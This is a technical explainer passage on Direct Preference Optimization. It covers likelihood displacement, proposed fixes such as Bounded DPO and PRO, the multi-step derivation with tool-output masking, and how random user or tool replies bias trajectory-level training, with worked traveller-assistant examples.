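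For longer responses, the analysis leads to the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred response and H_l the sum along the rejected one. The score is

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

A high CHES score means the model represents the two responses similarly. The theory treats hidden embeddings as freely adjustable parameters, which they are not, so its practical value depends on the experiments. Razin and colleagues divided UltraFeedback pairs by CHES score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs. Preferred responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, and gained probability in subsets with low scores. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict the outcome.

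The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each generate two responses per request, and labelled refusals as preferred. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the two were very similar. DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on unseen requests. Unfamiliar text can't explain the drops, because each model generated its own training pairs.

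Both models are small by current standards, and the training set contained only unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues also think that displacement may often be benign in general instruction training, where DPO has a good record. The experiment still shows that the loss on correctly labelled pairs can fall while the model produces more of the behaviour that the labels mark as worse.

### Why the rejected response matters so much

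*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the rejected response. If the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4, training can make that response at most 2.5 times as probable, which adds at most β log 2.5 to the difference between the implicit rewards. The rejected response's probability can fall from, say, 0.1 toward zero, which increases the difference without limit. When the preferred response wins every comparison between the two, training can therefore bring the loss close to its minimum just by lowering the rejected response's probability.

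This asymmetry concerns what the loss allows. The two log-probabilities have equal and opposite weights in the gradient, so the effect of a particular update on each still depends on the shared parameters. Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback and found that both log-probabilities fell under DPO, the rejected one faster. Such long training on so little data exaggerates the effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related pattern called squeezing, where both responses in the pair become less likely while probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely.

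### Repairs and their limits

Preference pairs do not determine the absolute probabilities of responses, so a fix has to add something that does. A common one is to add the fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, −α log π_θ(y_w | x), which directly rewards a high probability. Cho and colleagues object that this term soon dominates. It multiplies the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability by α, while DPO's own factor is at most β. With the usual settings of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the added term's factor is at least ten times as large. In their Qwen experiment, it drove the probability of the preferred responses towards 100%, far from the reference model. A much smaller α did not solve the original problem.

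DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty only when the preferred response's probability falls below its level under the reference model, so it adds no extra incentive to raise the probability above that level. In a small artificial task with four responses per prompt, Cho and colleagues found that DPOP left the probability of one preferred response almost unchanged and, like DPO, failed to keep down the probabilities of some responses outside the data.

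Their own proposal, Bounded DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

λ π_θ(y_l | x) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y_l | x)

The mixture cannot fall below (1 − λ) π_ref(y_l | x), so making the rejected response even less likely soon does little to reduce the loss. If training starts at the reference model and the loss falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least 1 − λ times its original probability. At the recommended λ = 0.5 that is half, so some displacement remains possible. On IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, Bounded DPO scored 27.15 against 25.25 for DPO with the small Qwen model, and 74.28 against 72.73 with a 7-billion-parameter version. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their proofs cover a single pair per prompt. For such a pair, the minimum of their loss gives the preferred response a probability of 1. In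 the traveller's case, that policy would always ask the question and score only 0.796 on the original objective, less than the reference model.

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) scores each response separately. Its loss, as *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) gives it, is

L_NCA = −log σ(r̂_w) − ½ log σ(−r̂_w) − ½ log σ(−r̂_l)

where r̂_w and r̂_l are the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected response. The two terms in r̂_w balance at log 2, so the preferred response has a definite target above its starting point. The target is the same whether the response narrowly beat its rival or was far better.

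Razin and colleagues filtered the data without changing the loss, keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding the fine-tuning loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked as well, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more. A developer who relies on filtering may therefore have to discard most of a dataset of this kind.

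Guo and colleagues try to restore the constraint on absolute probabilities that the cancellation removed. They rewrite the DPO loss as a term that rewards preferred responses plus a regulariser that holds the policy near the reference model. The regulariser needs no preference labels. It would determine the absolute probabilities if it covered all possible pairs of responses, but standard DPO computes it only for pairs in the dataset. Covering all pairs is infeasible, so their method, PRO, pools all unseen responses into one artificial response, whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled ones. In one version for preference pairs, this amounts to adding comparisons between each labelled response and the pool, with each side winning half the time.

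In the traveller's example, the pool is the expression of sympathy. If it receives half of the sampling weight, the best policy is about (0.406, 0.389, 0.205), and the probability of sympathy can no longer grow to 90%. But the added comparisons are fictitious, since judges would prefer the question to the sympathy 88% of the time. They also weaken the real signal, so the policy now implies that judges prefer the question to the advice in 61% of cases instead of 73%.

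In Guo and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the pairwise version of PRO scored 29.02 on IFEval, against 19.22 for DPO, and about the same as DPO on several other benchmarks. PRO also adds a setting, the weight of the regulariser, and the results can depend heavily on it. When Guo and colleagues trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data after discarding 99% of the positive examples, their initial settings gave a win rate of 5.57% and much meaningless text. Tuning the weight raised the win rate to 57.21%.

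None of these repairs has resolved displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) seeks a replacement for the KL penalty, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue, especially for pairs whose responses the model barely distinguishes.

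## Why the derivation extends to many steps when transitions are deterministic

In the single-response derivation, one unknown value, V(x), cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. An interaction with several steps has an unknown value at every state, and two trajectories that start together usually pass through different states. The DPO loss is valid only if all of these values cancel. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) shows that they do cancel when the current state and action determine the next state.

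### A value for every state

Let s_0 be the first state, a_t the action at step t and r(s_t, a_t) the reward for that action. The optimal policy now maximises the total reward minus a KL penalty at every step:

E[Σ_t (r(s_t, a_t) − β log(π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)))]

It is easiest to solve this backwards. At the last step nothing follows, so the problem is the single-response one, with the state in place of the prompt, and its solution gives that state a value. One step earlier, each action earns its own reward and leads to a state whose value we already know. The action value is the sum of the two:

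Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_t+1)

Choosing among the actions is then another one-step problem, with Q in place of the score:

Z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

V(s) = β log Z(s)

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

Repeating this step backward to s_0 solves the whole problem and gives each state its own partition function. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) defines Q the same way. Rafailov and colleagues also include β log π_ref in Q, which changes the formulas but not the policy.

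Taking the logarithm of the last equation and inserting the definition of Q gives

β log(π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_t+1) − V(s_t)

The left side is the implicit reward of a single action. It equals the action's own reward plus the change in value it causes, a sum called the advantage in reinforcement learning.

Adding up this equation over a trajectory makes the intermediate values disappear. V(s_1) enters with a plus sign at the first step and with a minus sign at the second, V(s_2) does the same one step later, and so on. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the final state has a value of zero, only the first value remains:

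Σ_t β log(π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)) = Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) − V(s_0)

Two trajectories from the same starting state share V(s_0), so it cancels when we subtract one trajectory's total reward from the other's. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model with total reward as the score, the probability of preferring trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ is the sigmoid σ of the difference between their summed implicit rewards.

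When the actions are the tokens of a single response, their log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of the complete response. The loss is therefore the ordinary DPO loss, and the code does not change. The multi-step derivation shows that this loss also allows for rewards in the middle of a trajectory, and it gives each token's log-ratio a meaning.

### A two-step example

Suppose the traveller's assistant can check a timetable before it answers. The timetable is a saved file, so the same query always returns the same text. The assistant first checks or skips the check, then either names a train or gives general advice. Checking subtracts 0.5 points because the traveller has to wait. Naming a train earns 2 points after a check and 0 without one, because it is then only a guess. General advice earns 0 after a check and 1 without one. The reference model checks 20% of the time and gives each kind of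 answer half the time, and β is 1.

Working backwards gives a value of log(0.5 · e² + 0.5) = 1.434 for the state after a check and log(0.5 + 0.5 · e) = 0.620 for the state after skipping. The action values at the start are −0.5 + 1.434 = 0.934 for checking and 0.620 for skipping. The starting value is therefore log(0.2 · e^0.934 + 0.8 · e^0.620) = 0.691.

| Trajectory | Total reward | Log-ratio, step 1 | Log-ratio, step 2 | Sum | Sum + V(s_0) |
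|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check, name a train | 1.5 | 0.243 | 0.566 | 0.809 | 1.5 |
| Check, general advice | −0.5 | 0.243 | −1.434 | −1.191 | −0.5 |
| Skip, name a train | 0 | −0.071 | −0.620 | −0.691 | 0 |
| Skip, general advice | 1 | −0.071 | 0.380 | 0.309 | 1 |

Adding the starting value to each trajectory's sum of log-ratios gives its total reward, even though the trajectories pass through different middle states with different values. A judge prefers the first trajectory to the last with probability σ(0.5) = 0.622, whether we calculate it from the total rewards (1.5 and 1) or the summed log-ratios (0.809 and 0.309).

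Checking has a negative reward but a positive log-ratio, because it leads to a state in which the assistant can do better. The optimal policy checks in 25% of cases instead of 20%.

### What the cancellation requires

Four conditions come on top of those that carry over from the single-response case, such as a positive reference probability and logistic choices:

1. Both trajectories start from the same state. Otherwise two different starting values remain in the difference.
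2. The final state has a value of zero, so no reward follows it. If developers cut a trajectory off halfway, the value of the state where it stops stays in the sum.
3. The state and the action fix the next state. When a reply is random, Q contains an average over several possible next states, and the value of the state that actually follows need not match this average.
4. The KL penalty applies at every step. It produces the log-ratio at each state, and without it the value would be the maximum of the action values instead of the logarithm of a partition function.

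The loss must also sum the log-ratios over turns, but some developers average them. *When and What to Teach* (2026), a paper on web agents, defines the log-probability of a trajectory as the mean over its turns. If the preferred trajectory has n_w turns and the rejected one has n_l, averaging leaves V(s_0) · (1/n_l − 1/n_w) in the difference. This term is zero only if the trajectories have equal length or V(s_0) is zero. Averaging may still be a sensible way to avoid favouring long or short trajectories, but this derivation doesn't support it.

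### What comparisons reveal about single tokens

It is tempting to read each token's log-ratio as the score that the judge gave that token. But many different sets of token rewards lead to the same comparisons. Take any function Φ of the state that is zero at every final state, and define new rewards:

r′(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + Φ(s_t+1) − Φ(s_t)

Φ is called a potential function. Its intermediate values cancel as those of V did, so the total reward of every trajectory from s_0 changes by the same amount, −Φ(s_0). Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such a change does not affect the optimal policy, and Rafailov and colleagues add that it does not affect the preference probabilities either. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) notes that the potential has to be fixed and depend only on the state.

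In the example, if Φ is 1 after a check and 0 everywhere else, checking scores 0.5 points instead of −0.5, and the two answers that can follow it score 1 and −1 instead of 2 and 0. Every number in the table stays the same, so no number of comparisons between complete trajectories could show whether the traveller dislikes waiting or likes seeing the assistant be thorough.

DPO again selects the equivalent reward for which Z equals 1, now at every state. This reward is the advantage. It explains the judge's choice poorly, since an early token can have a low advantage simply because it tends to lead to a bad ending. For the same reason, we can conclude little from the fact that any language model is the optimal policy for some token-level reward. The model's own log-ratios are such a reward, whether or not anyone would want it.

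#### Evidence that DPO learns token-level credit

Rafailov and colleagues looked for useful token-level credit in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant was offered an entry-level position at $38,000. They changed a correct summary to mention $250,000 and a management position. The implicit rewards of the wrong tokens stood out, while those of the other tokens barely changed, even though the training data only compared whole summaries. The researchers show a handful of such cases and call for a larger study.

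The gradient pushes all tokens in a preferred response with the same weight, whether they are good or bad, and pushes all tokens in the rejected response equally hard in the other direction. Training can separate good tokens from bad ones only through contrast across many pairs. A harmless phrase appears in preferred and rejected responses about equally often, so its pushes roughly cancel, while a typical error appears mostly in rejected responses. With long trajectories and few pairs, much of this contrast is missing.

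Later work suggests that the resulting credit assignment is rough. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's implicit reward during training. The overall ranking of tokens moved closer to the final ranking, but the top 20% still only partly overlapped with the final top 20%. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) describes DPO on whole trajectories as coarse supervision for multi-turn reasoning.

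In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B to decide when to call "skills", ready-made procedures for tasks in a simulated household. The agent initially completed 75.8% of the tasks. After one round of DPO on pairs of successful and failed episodes, it completed 75.0%. When they added pairs that shared the same history and differed in whether the agent called a skill at that point, success rose to 82.8%. In theory, whole-episode comparisons assign credit correctly if there are enough of them, but this experiment evidently had too few.

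*TGDPO* (2025) derives a version of DPO that uses existing token-level rewards to guide training. The original DPO loss has no term for such rewards.

#### Searching with a trained policy

The token-level derivation has a practical use at the moment of generation. If we stop the telescoping sum after k steps, it reads

Σ β log π*(a_t | s_t) = Σ [r(s_t, a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t | s_t)] + V(s_k) − V(s_0)

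where both sums run over the first k steps. The probability of an unfinished text under the optimal policy therefore already takes into account how well the text can end. Ranking unfinished texts by probability gives the same order as ranking them with a separately trained value function.

Beam search keeps several of the most probable unfinished texts at each step. Rafailov and colleagues used it to summarize 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 compared each summary with the human-preferred one. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam. With more than five, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell. A trained model only approximates π*, and a wider search also finds more texts that the model's implicit reward overrates.

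### When the model calls a tool

Xiong and colleagues studied models that solve mathematical problems with a Python interpreter. The model reasons and writes code, the interpreter runs the code and returns its output, and the model continues from there, for at most six rounds.

For most such problems, the code fully determines the output. The same program prints the same result every time, so the transition is deterministic even though another piece of software produces the text. All the values cancel as before. Xiong and colleagues call the resulting loss multi-turn DPO, or M-DPO:

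L_M-DPO = −E[log σ(β Σ_h log(π_θ(a_h^w | s_h^w) / π_ref(a_h^w | s_h^w)) − β Σ_h log(π_θ(a_h^l | s_h^l) / π_ref(a_h^l | s_h^l)))]

Here h counts the rounds, and w and l mark the preferred and the rejected trajectory. (The published equation has the two sums in the opposite order, which would train the model towards the rejected trajectory.)

We can reach the same formula faster by inserting whole-trajectory probabilities into the single-response loss. The transition probabilities are the same for π_θ and π_ref, so they cancel. Xiong and colleagues warn against relying on this argument, because the transition probabilities cancel in any environment, random or not, while the loss leads to the optimal policy in general only if the values cancel too. With random replies, an extra term remains.

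Even tools are only approximately deterministic. A program may draw random numbers or query a live website, and *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) points out that agents' observations may be random or full of arbitrary strings such as IDs. This randomness breaks the cancellation only if the value of the next state depends on it, and a different ID seldom affects how well the model can do from there.

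#### Why the tool's output stays out of the loss

The sums in M-DPO include only the tokens the model wrote. An ordinary DPO loss computed on the complete transcript also includes the probabilities that π_θ and π_ref assign to each token of the interpreter's output, as if the model had written it. These probabilities differ and don't cancel, so training changes the model's predictions about the interpreter. If a failed attempt contains a long error message, much of the gradient may go toward lowering the probability the model assigns to that message.

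The remedy is to mask the interpreter's output, so that it stays in the text the model reads but does not count toward the loss. Xiong and colleagues did this by labeling those tokens −100, a value their training code ignored.

#### The M-DPO experiments

They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 510,000 worked solutions with code. They then ran three rounds of preference training, on 60,000 questions in all. In each round they sampled 30 trajectories per question, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous one. A program checked the final answers, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect trajectory. They discarded trajectories that reached the correct answer by ignoring an error in the code, since the model had probably memorised those answers.

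The tests were GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set of 5,000. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, then on MATH. The unmasked version treats the whole transcript as one response.

| Model | After fine-tuning | DPO without a mask | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-it-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
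| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-it-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

The models date from 2024, so their scores are now useful only for comparing methods. Masking raised scores by 1.1 to 2.5 points over the unmasked loss. The smallest difference is about one standard error of a GSM8K score, so it would be weak evidence alone, but the masked version scored higher in all eight comparisons. The unmasked loss still improved every model, so violating this part of the derivation reduced the gains but did not eliminate them.

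Other choices mattered as much or more, as ablations with Gemma-1.1-it-7B showed:

| Version of M-DPO | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (β = 0.1, reference updated every round) | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Fixed reference model | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| β = 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| β = 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| 6 trajectories per question instead of 30 | 82.0 | 49.2 |
| Trajectories from the current model only | 83.1 | 49.5 |
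| Fine-tuning loss added | 81.7 | 49.5 |

Replacing the reference model with the latest policy after every round had the largest effect. This lets the policy drift away from its starting point, so over three rounds it no longer optimises the objective the loss is derived from, which penalises divergence from a fixed π_ref. Xiong and colleagues argue that it approaches the objective without a penalty, which suits a task where a program can check the answer.

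The labels also differ from what the theory assumes. If a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, a Bradley-Terry judge would prefer the correct trajectory 73% of the time, but the program labels it as preferred every time. The experiment therefore supports masking as a practice, but it can't confirm that the trained model reaches the optimum in the derivation.

Adding the fine-tuning loss raised the probability of the preferred trajectories, as its advocates intend, but lowered accuracy. The loss did help when the model had received only 100 steps of fine-tuning beforehand. With more than 16 attempts per question, models with and without preference training solved about the same share of questions, so M-DPO seems to have made correct solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

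### Masking in recent agents

By 2026, masking had become routine in agent training, mostly with reinforcement learning. The guide *What Broke & Why* tells developers to train on the agent's thoughts, tool calls and final answer, and to mask tool results and retrieved passages. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) combines a KL-penalised objective with a mask over retrieved text. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, gives another reason for masking. Without a mask, the model would learn to reproduce database rows instead of learning to look them up.

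Some researchers deliberately train on a little of this text. *ECHO* (2026) adds a loss with a small weight for predicting the output of a computer terminal. At a weight of 0.1, the agent stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 it could collapse into issuing commands with predictable, useless output. It is also unclear whether agents gain from such training because they learn how their environment behaves. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) replaced the true observations with mismatched ones during training. Predictions became much less accurate, but the agents still performed substantially better than the base model.

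Developers who use DPO for agents also build pairs that share a starting state in the middle of a task. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) looked for the points where two attempts at a customer-service task diverge, and trained on 161 such pairs. The average reward over 375 tasks rose from 0.338 to 0.355, a small gain for a test of this size.

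Chen and colleagues likewise branch from a shared history, but mask everything after the agent's next few turns. A sum that stops there still contains the value of the state where it stops, so only training on all remaining turns fits the derivation. In practice, masking the later turns made no visible difference. The success rate was 82.8% when training on three turns and 82.0% when training on all of them. All the success rates they report for these tasks are consistent with a test set of 128 episodes, in which case the gap would be a single episode.

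*InfoPO* (2026) applies the same kind of mask to conversations, excluding the user's messages from the loss. It trains with reinforcement learning, where this is correct even if users reply unpredictably. The policy doesn't control the probabilities of the replies, and the gradient averages over the replies that occur. In DPO, the same mask removes the user's words from the loss but doesn't account for the values of the states those words lead to.

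## What changes when users or tools reply unpredictably

When users or tools reply at random, the values of the states in the middle of a trajectory no longer cancel. DPO on complete trajectories can then converge to a policy that prefers the worse action, no matter how many comparisons it is trained on.

### The luck term

When the reply is random, the action value averages over the states that may follow:

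Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + E[V(s_t+1) | s_t, a_t]

Nothing else in the backward calculation changes. The implicit reward of an action under the optimal policy is still its action value minus the value of the state:

β log(π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)) = r(s_t, a_t) + E[V(s_t+1) | s_t, a_t] − V(s_t)

In the telescoping sum, the plus sign now belongs to an average over possible next states, while the minus sign belongs to the value of the state that actually came next. The difference between the two remains at every step. Xiong and colleagues collect these differences in an extra term, C:

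Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) = Σ_t β log(π*(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)) + V(s_0) + C

C = Σ_t (V(s_t+1) − E[V(s_t+1) | s_t, a_t])

(Two intermediate equations in their paper omit β before the logarithm, but the final one includes it.)

C measures luck. If a message leads on average to a state worth 2 points and the user's reply happens to produce one worth 5, that step adds 3 to C. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) derive a term of the same form for reinforcement learning in general, although their values refer to a fixed policy without a KL penalty. They split the total reward of a trajectory into the average reward from its starting state, the effect of the agent's actions (skill) and the effect of the environment's random moves (luck).

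Xiong and colleagues also give a bound on its size. With a probability of at least 0.9,

|C| ≤ 4 · √(Σ_t σ_t²)

where σ_t² is the variance of the next state's value, given the current state and action. They attribute the bound to "some simple math". Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean, gives this result if each σ_t² stands for an average over trajectories. The luck at each step averages zero whatever happened before, so the variances of the steps add up. A deviation of more than four standard deviations then has a probability of at most 1/16. For ten turns with a standard deviation of 0.5 points each, the bound is 6.3 points. It limits the luck in a single trajectory but doesn't say how far the trained policy will be from the optimum.

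When two trajectories start from the same state, V(s_0) still cancels in the comparison, but the difference in luck, C₁ − C₂, remains because each trajectory receives its own replies. If the replies are independent, the variance of this difference is the sum of the two variances, so the comparison is noisier than either trajectory alone. The luck would cancel only if chance shifted both trajectories' scores by the same amount, as when one outage hurts two attempts equally.

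### A gamble against a certain result

Suppose the traveller's assistant can either ask the railway for a seat on the last express (action A) or send her the refund form (action B). Action A is worth 10 points if the railway agrees, which it does one time in five, and 0 if it refuses. Action B is always worth 1 point. The assistant has no further choice after either action. The reference model picks each action half the time, and β is 1.

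A is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average, and B is worth 1. The reference model gives them equal probability, so the optimal policy picks A with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.731. The starting value is log(0.5 · e² + 0.5 · e) = 1.620.

| Trajectory | Total reward | Implicit reward | Luck | Implicit reward + V(s_0) + luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, railway agrees | 10 | 0.380 | 8 | 10 |
| A, railway refuses | 0 | 0.380 | −2 | 0 |
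| B | 1 | −0.620 | 0 | 1 |

The two trajectories that begin with A differ by 10 points in reward, but every policy gives them the same implicit reward because the model did the same thing in both.

Now let raters compare complete trajectories and judge how things turned out. If the railway agreed, A leads by 9 points, and if it refused, A trails by 1 point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A therefore wins

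0.2 · σ(9) + 0.8 · σ(−1) = 0.2 × 0.9999 + 0.8 × 0.2689 = 0.415

of its comparisons with B. DPO adjusts the policy until the predicted win rate matches this frequency. With β = 1 and a reference model that treats both actions alike, the predicted win rate of A is simply the policy's probability of A. The trained model therefore picks A with probability 0.415 and reverses the correct order.

More data would only make the estimate of 0.415 more precise. On the original objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, the trained policy scores 1.401, compared with 1.620 for the optimum and 1.5 for the untrained reference model, so training made the model worse. A smaller β increases the error. At β = 0.1, the same comparisons produce a policy that picks A about 3% of the time, although the optimal policy would now pick it almost always.

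The luck in A averages zero, but it doesn't average out in the comparisons because the logistic function flattens at large leads. A lead of 4 points already wins 98% of comparisons and a lead of 9 points wins 99.99%, so A's win rate depends mostly on how often it turns out better and hardly at all on how large its rare success is. If a program always labels the higher outcome as the winner, the size has even less effect. A then wins exactly 20% of its comparisons, and DPO picks it 20% of the time.

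The harm from luck depends on its size and the shape of its distribution. In each row below, A is worth 2 points on average and B is always worth 1, so the correct probability of A is 0.731.

| Outcome of A | Luck | Probability of A after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 0 | 0.731 |
| 3 or 1, equally likely | ±1 | 0.690 |
| 5 or −1, equally likely | ±3 | 0.551 |
| 10 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | +8 or −2 | 0.415 |
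| 3 with probability 0.9, otherwise −7 | +1 or −9 | 0.793 |

Randomness in user or tool replies that helps and hurts equally pulls the policy towards an even split between two actions, but it can't reverse their order. Skewed randomness can reverse the order, because trajectory-level DPO undervalues actions that rarely succeed but have excellent results when they do, and overvalues actions that usually go well but sometimes go very badly.

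The second kind of error is more worrying for an agent that can do real damage. Suppose the assistant can recommend a tight connection that is worth 2 points nine times in ten but otherwise strands the traveller overnight, which is worth −18. Its average value is 0, one point below the refund form. It still wins 66% of its comparisons with the form, so a policy trained with DPO recommends it in about two thirds of cases, while the optimal policy would recommend it in 27%.

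These numbers all apply to raters who judge outcomes. A rater who judged the decision itself, knowing the odds, would prefer the request for a seat 73.1% of the time, and training with the ordinary loss would lead to the correct policy.

#### Two-stage RLHF no longer agrees with DPO

Two-stage RLHF can reach the right answer from the same outcome-based comparisons. Its reward model scores the whole transcript, including the railway's reply, so it can learn that the three trajectories are worth 10, 0 and 1 (up to a shared constant). Reinforcement learning then samples actions and replies and averages the scores over the replies that occur, so it correctly compares an average of 2 with 1.

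When users or tools reply unpredictably, DPO and two-stage RLHF are not equivalent, even with unlimited data and a perfect Bradley-Terry judge. A reward model can score the same action differently depending on the reply that follows, but a policy's log-ratios can't do this once developers mask the replies, because they then depend only on what the model wrote.

### When the derivation treats replies as choices

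A shorter derivation seems to avoid the luck term altogether. It treats the complete trajectory τ, including the replies, as a single response, and copies the formula for the optimal policy from the one-step case:

π*(τ) = π_ref(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

In the example, the probability of each trajectory under the reference model includes the probability of the railway's reply. The three numerators are

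- A, railway agrees: 0.5 × 0.2 × e¹⁰ = 2,202.6
- A, railway refuses: 0.5 × 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.4
- B: 0.5 × e¹ = 1.4

The trajectories that begin with A have 99.9% of the total, so the formula picks A with probability 0.999. But it also raises the railway's chance of agreeing after A from 20% to 99.98%. The formula describes the best distribution over trajectories for someone who can choose the railway's reply as well as the action.

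*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial on deriving policies from probability models, explains where this optimism comes from. The formula replaces the average value of the next state with a soft maximum, which in the notation used here is

β log E[exp(V(s_t+1)/β)]

For A this gives log(0.2 · e¹⁰ + 0.8) = 8.39 instead of 2, and σ(8.39 − 1) is again 0.999. The tutorial describes the result as risk-seeking, because a single very good outcome can dominate the calculation even when terrible outcomes are more likely. In effect, the agent may control the environment but is penalised for departing from the environment's true behaviour. Here, the penalty for making the railway agree almost every time is about log(1/0.2) = 1.6 points, which is small compared with the reward of 10.

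In this example the optimism favours the better action. But if the railway agreed to only one request in a hundred, A would be worth 0.1 points on average, far less than the refund form, and the formula would still pick A 98.8% of the time. The tutorial corrects this by holding the transition probabilities at their true values during the derivation, which restores the ordinary average.

Whether a trained model moves towards 0.999 or 0.415 depends on masking. Without a mask, DPO can also change the probabilities the model assigns to the railway's words, so it can give the two trajectories that begin with A different implicit rewards and fit every comparison exactly. If the reference model predicts replies correctly, the loss is lowest at the optimistic policy, where the model almost always chooses A and predicts that the railway will agree. With a mask, the loss counts only the model's own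 actions, and the result is 0.415. Masking is still right for the reasons Xiong and colleagues give, but when replies are random it introduces a different error from the one it removes.

### Correcting the loss with a value function

Xiong and colleagues point out that their loss is biased when a person or another language model supplies the replies. They propose to estimate the luck in each trajectory and include it in the comparison as a margin, an amount added to the difference between the implicit rewards. They describe this only in words, but their equation for the total reward implies the following loss:

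L = −E[log σ(r̂(τ_w) − r̂(τ_l) + Ĉ_w − Ĉ_l)]

Here r̂(τ) is the sum of the implicit rewards along the trajectory τ, and Ĉ_w and Ĉ_l are the estimated luck of the preferred and rejected trajectories.

Let d be the implicit reward of A minus that of B. When the railway agrees, the luck is 8 points, so the loss predicts that A wins with probability σ(d + 8), and the true frequency is σ(9). When the railway refuses, the luck is −2 points, so the prediction is σ(d − 2), and the true frequency is σ(−1). Setting d = 1 makes both predictions correct, and the policy picks A with probability σ(1) = 0.731. Without the margin, the same value of d had to fit win rates of 99.99% and 26.9%, and the best fit matched only their average.

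Accounting for luck removes most of what made DPO simple. Calculating a luck of 8 points requires knowing that the outcomes are worth 10 and 0. The comparisons don't directly provide these values, so a developer has to fit something like a reward model first. Calculating the margin also requires the values of states under the optimal policy, which is the policy that training is supposed to find. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network to estimate them, similar to the one Richemond and colleagues use for single responses. Each value is as hard to estimate by sampling as the partition function of a single prompt.

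When replies are unpredictable, the expected value after an action is an average over possible replies. Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating it by Monte Carlo, which means drawing many replies and averaging the results. The value after action A has a standard deviation of 4 points, so 16 sampled replies give a standard error of 1 point, and reducing the error to 0.1 points takes 1,600 replies.

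Errors in this average directly change the policy. If the value network estimates the railway's chance of agreeing at 30% instead of 20%, it calculates the average as 3 and the luck as +7 or −3. The loss is then lowest at d = 2, where the model picks A with probability 0.881.

The averaging requires several replies to the same action in the same state, which existing data rarely provide. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a paper on training agents with simulated users, notes that free-text conversations rarely reach an identical state twice, and its method groups turns by the agent's own description of the state. For a value-based margin, a developer would have to replay each action against a simulated user or rely on the value network to generalise between similar conversations. A simulated user introduces error if it replies differently from real users.

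Pan and Schölkopf faced a similar problem when they estimated skill and luck together. Their method requires the estimated luck to average zero after every action, but computing that average means summing over all possible next states, whose probabilities are unknown. They had to train a separate model of the transitions to approximate it. In the theoretical part of their paper, Xiong and colleagues show that learning from comparisons can be statistically efficient even with random transitions. Their theoretical algorithm also estimates the transition probabilities, along with the score, and then plans with the estimates, but their practical algorithm omits both the estimation and the planning.

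Xiong and colleagues left the corrected loss to future research, and they concede that using it would make the distinction between direct preference learning and reinforcement learning less clear. A developer who has a reward model, a value network and a user simulator already has most of the components needed for PPO.

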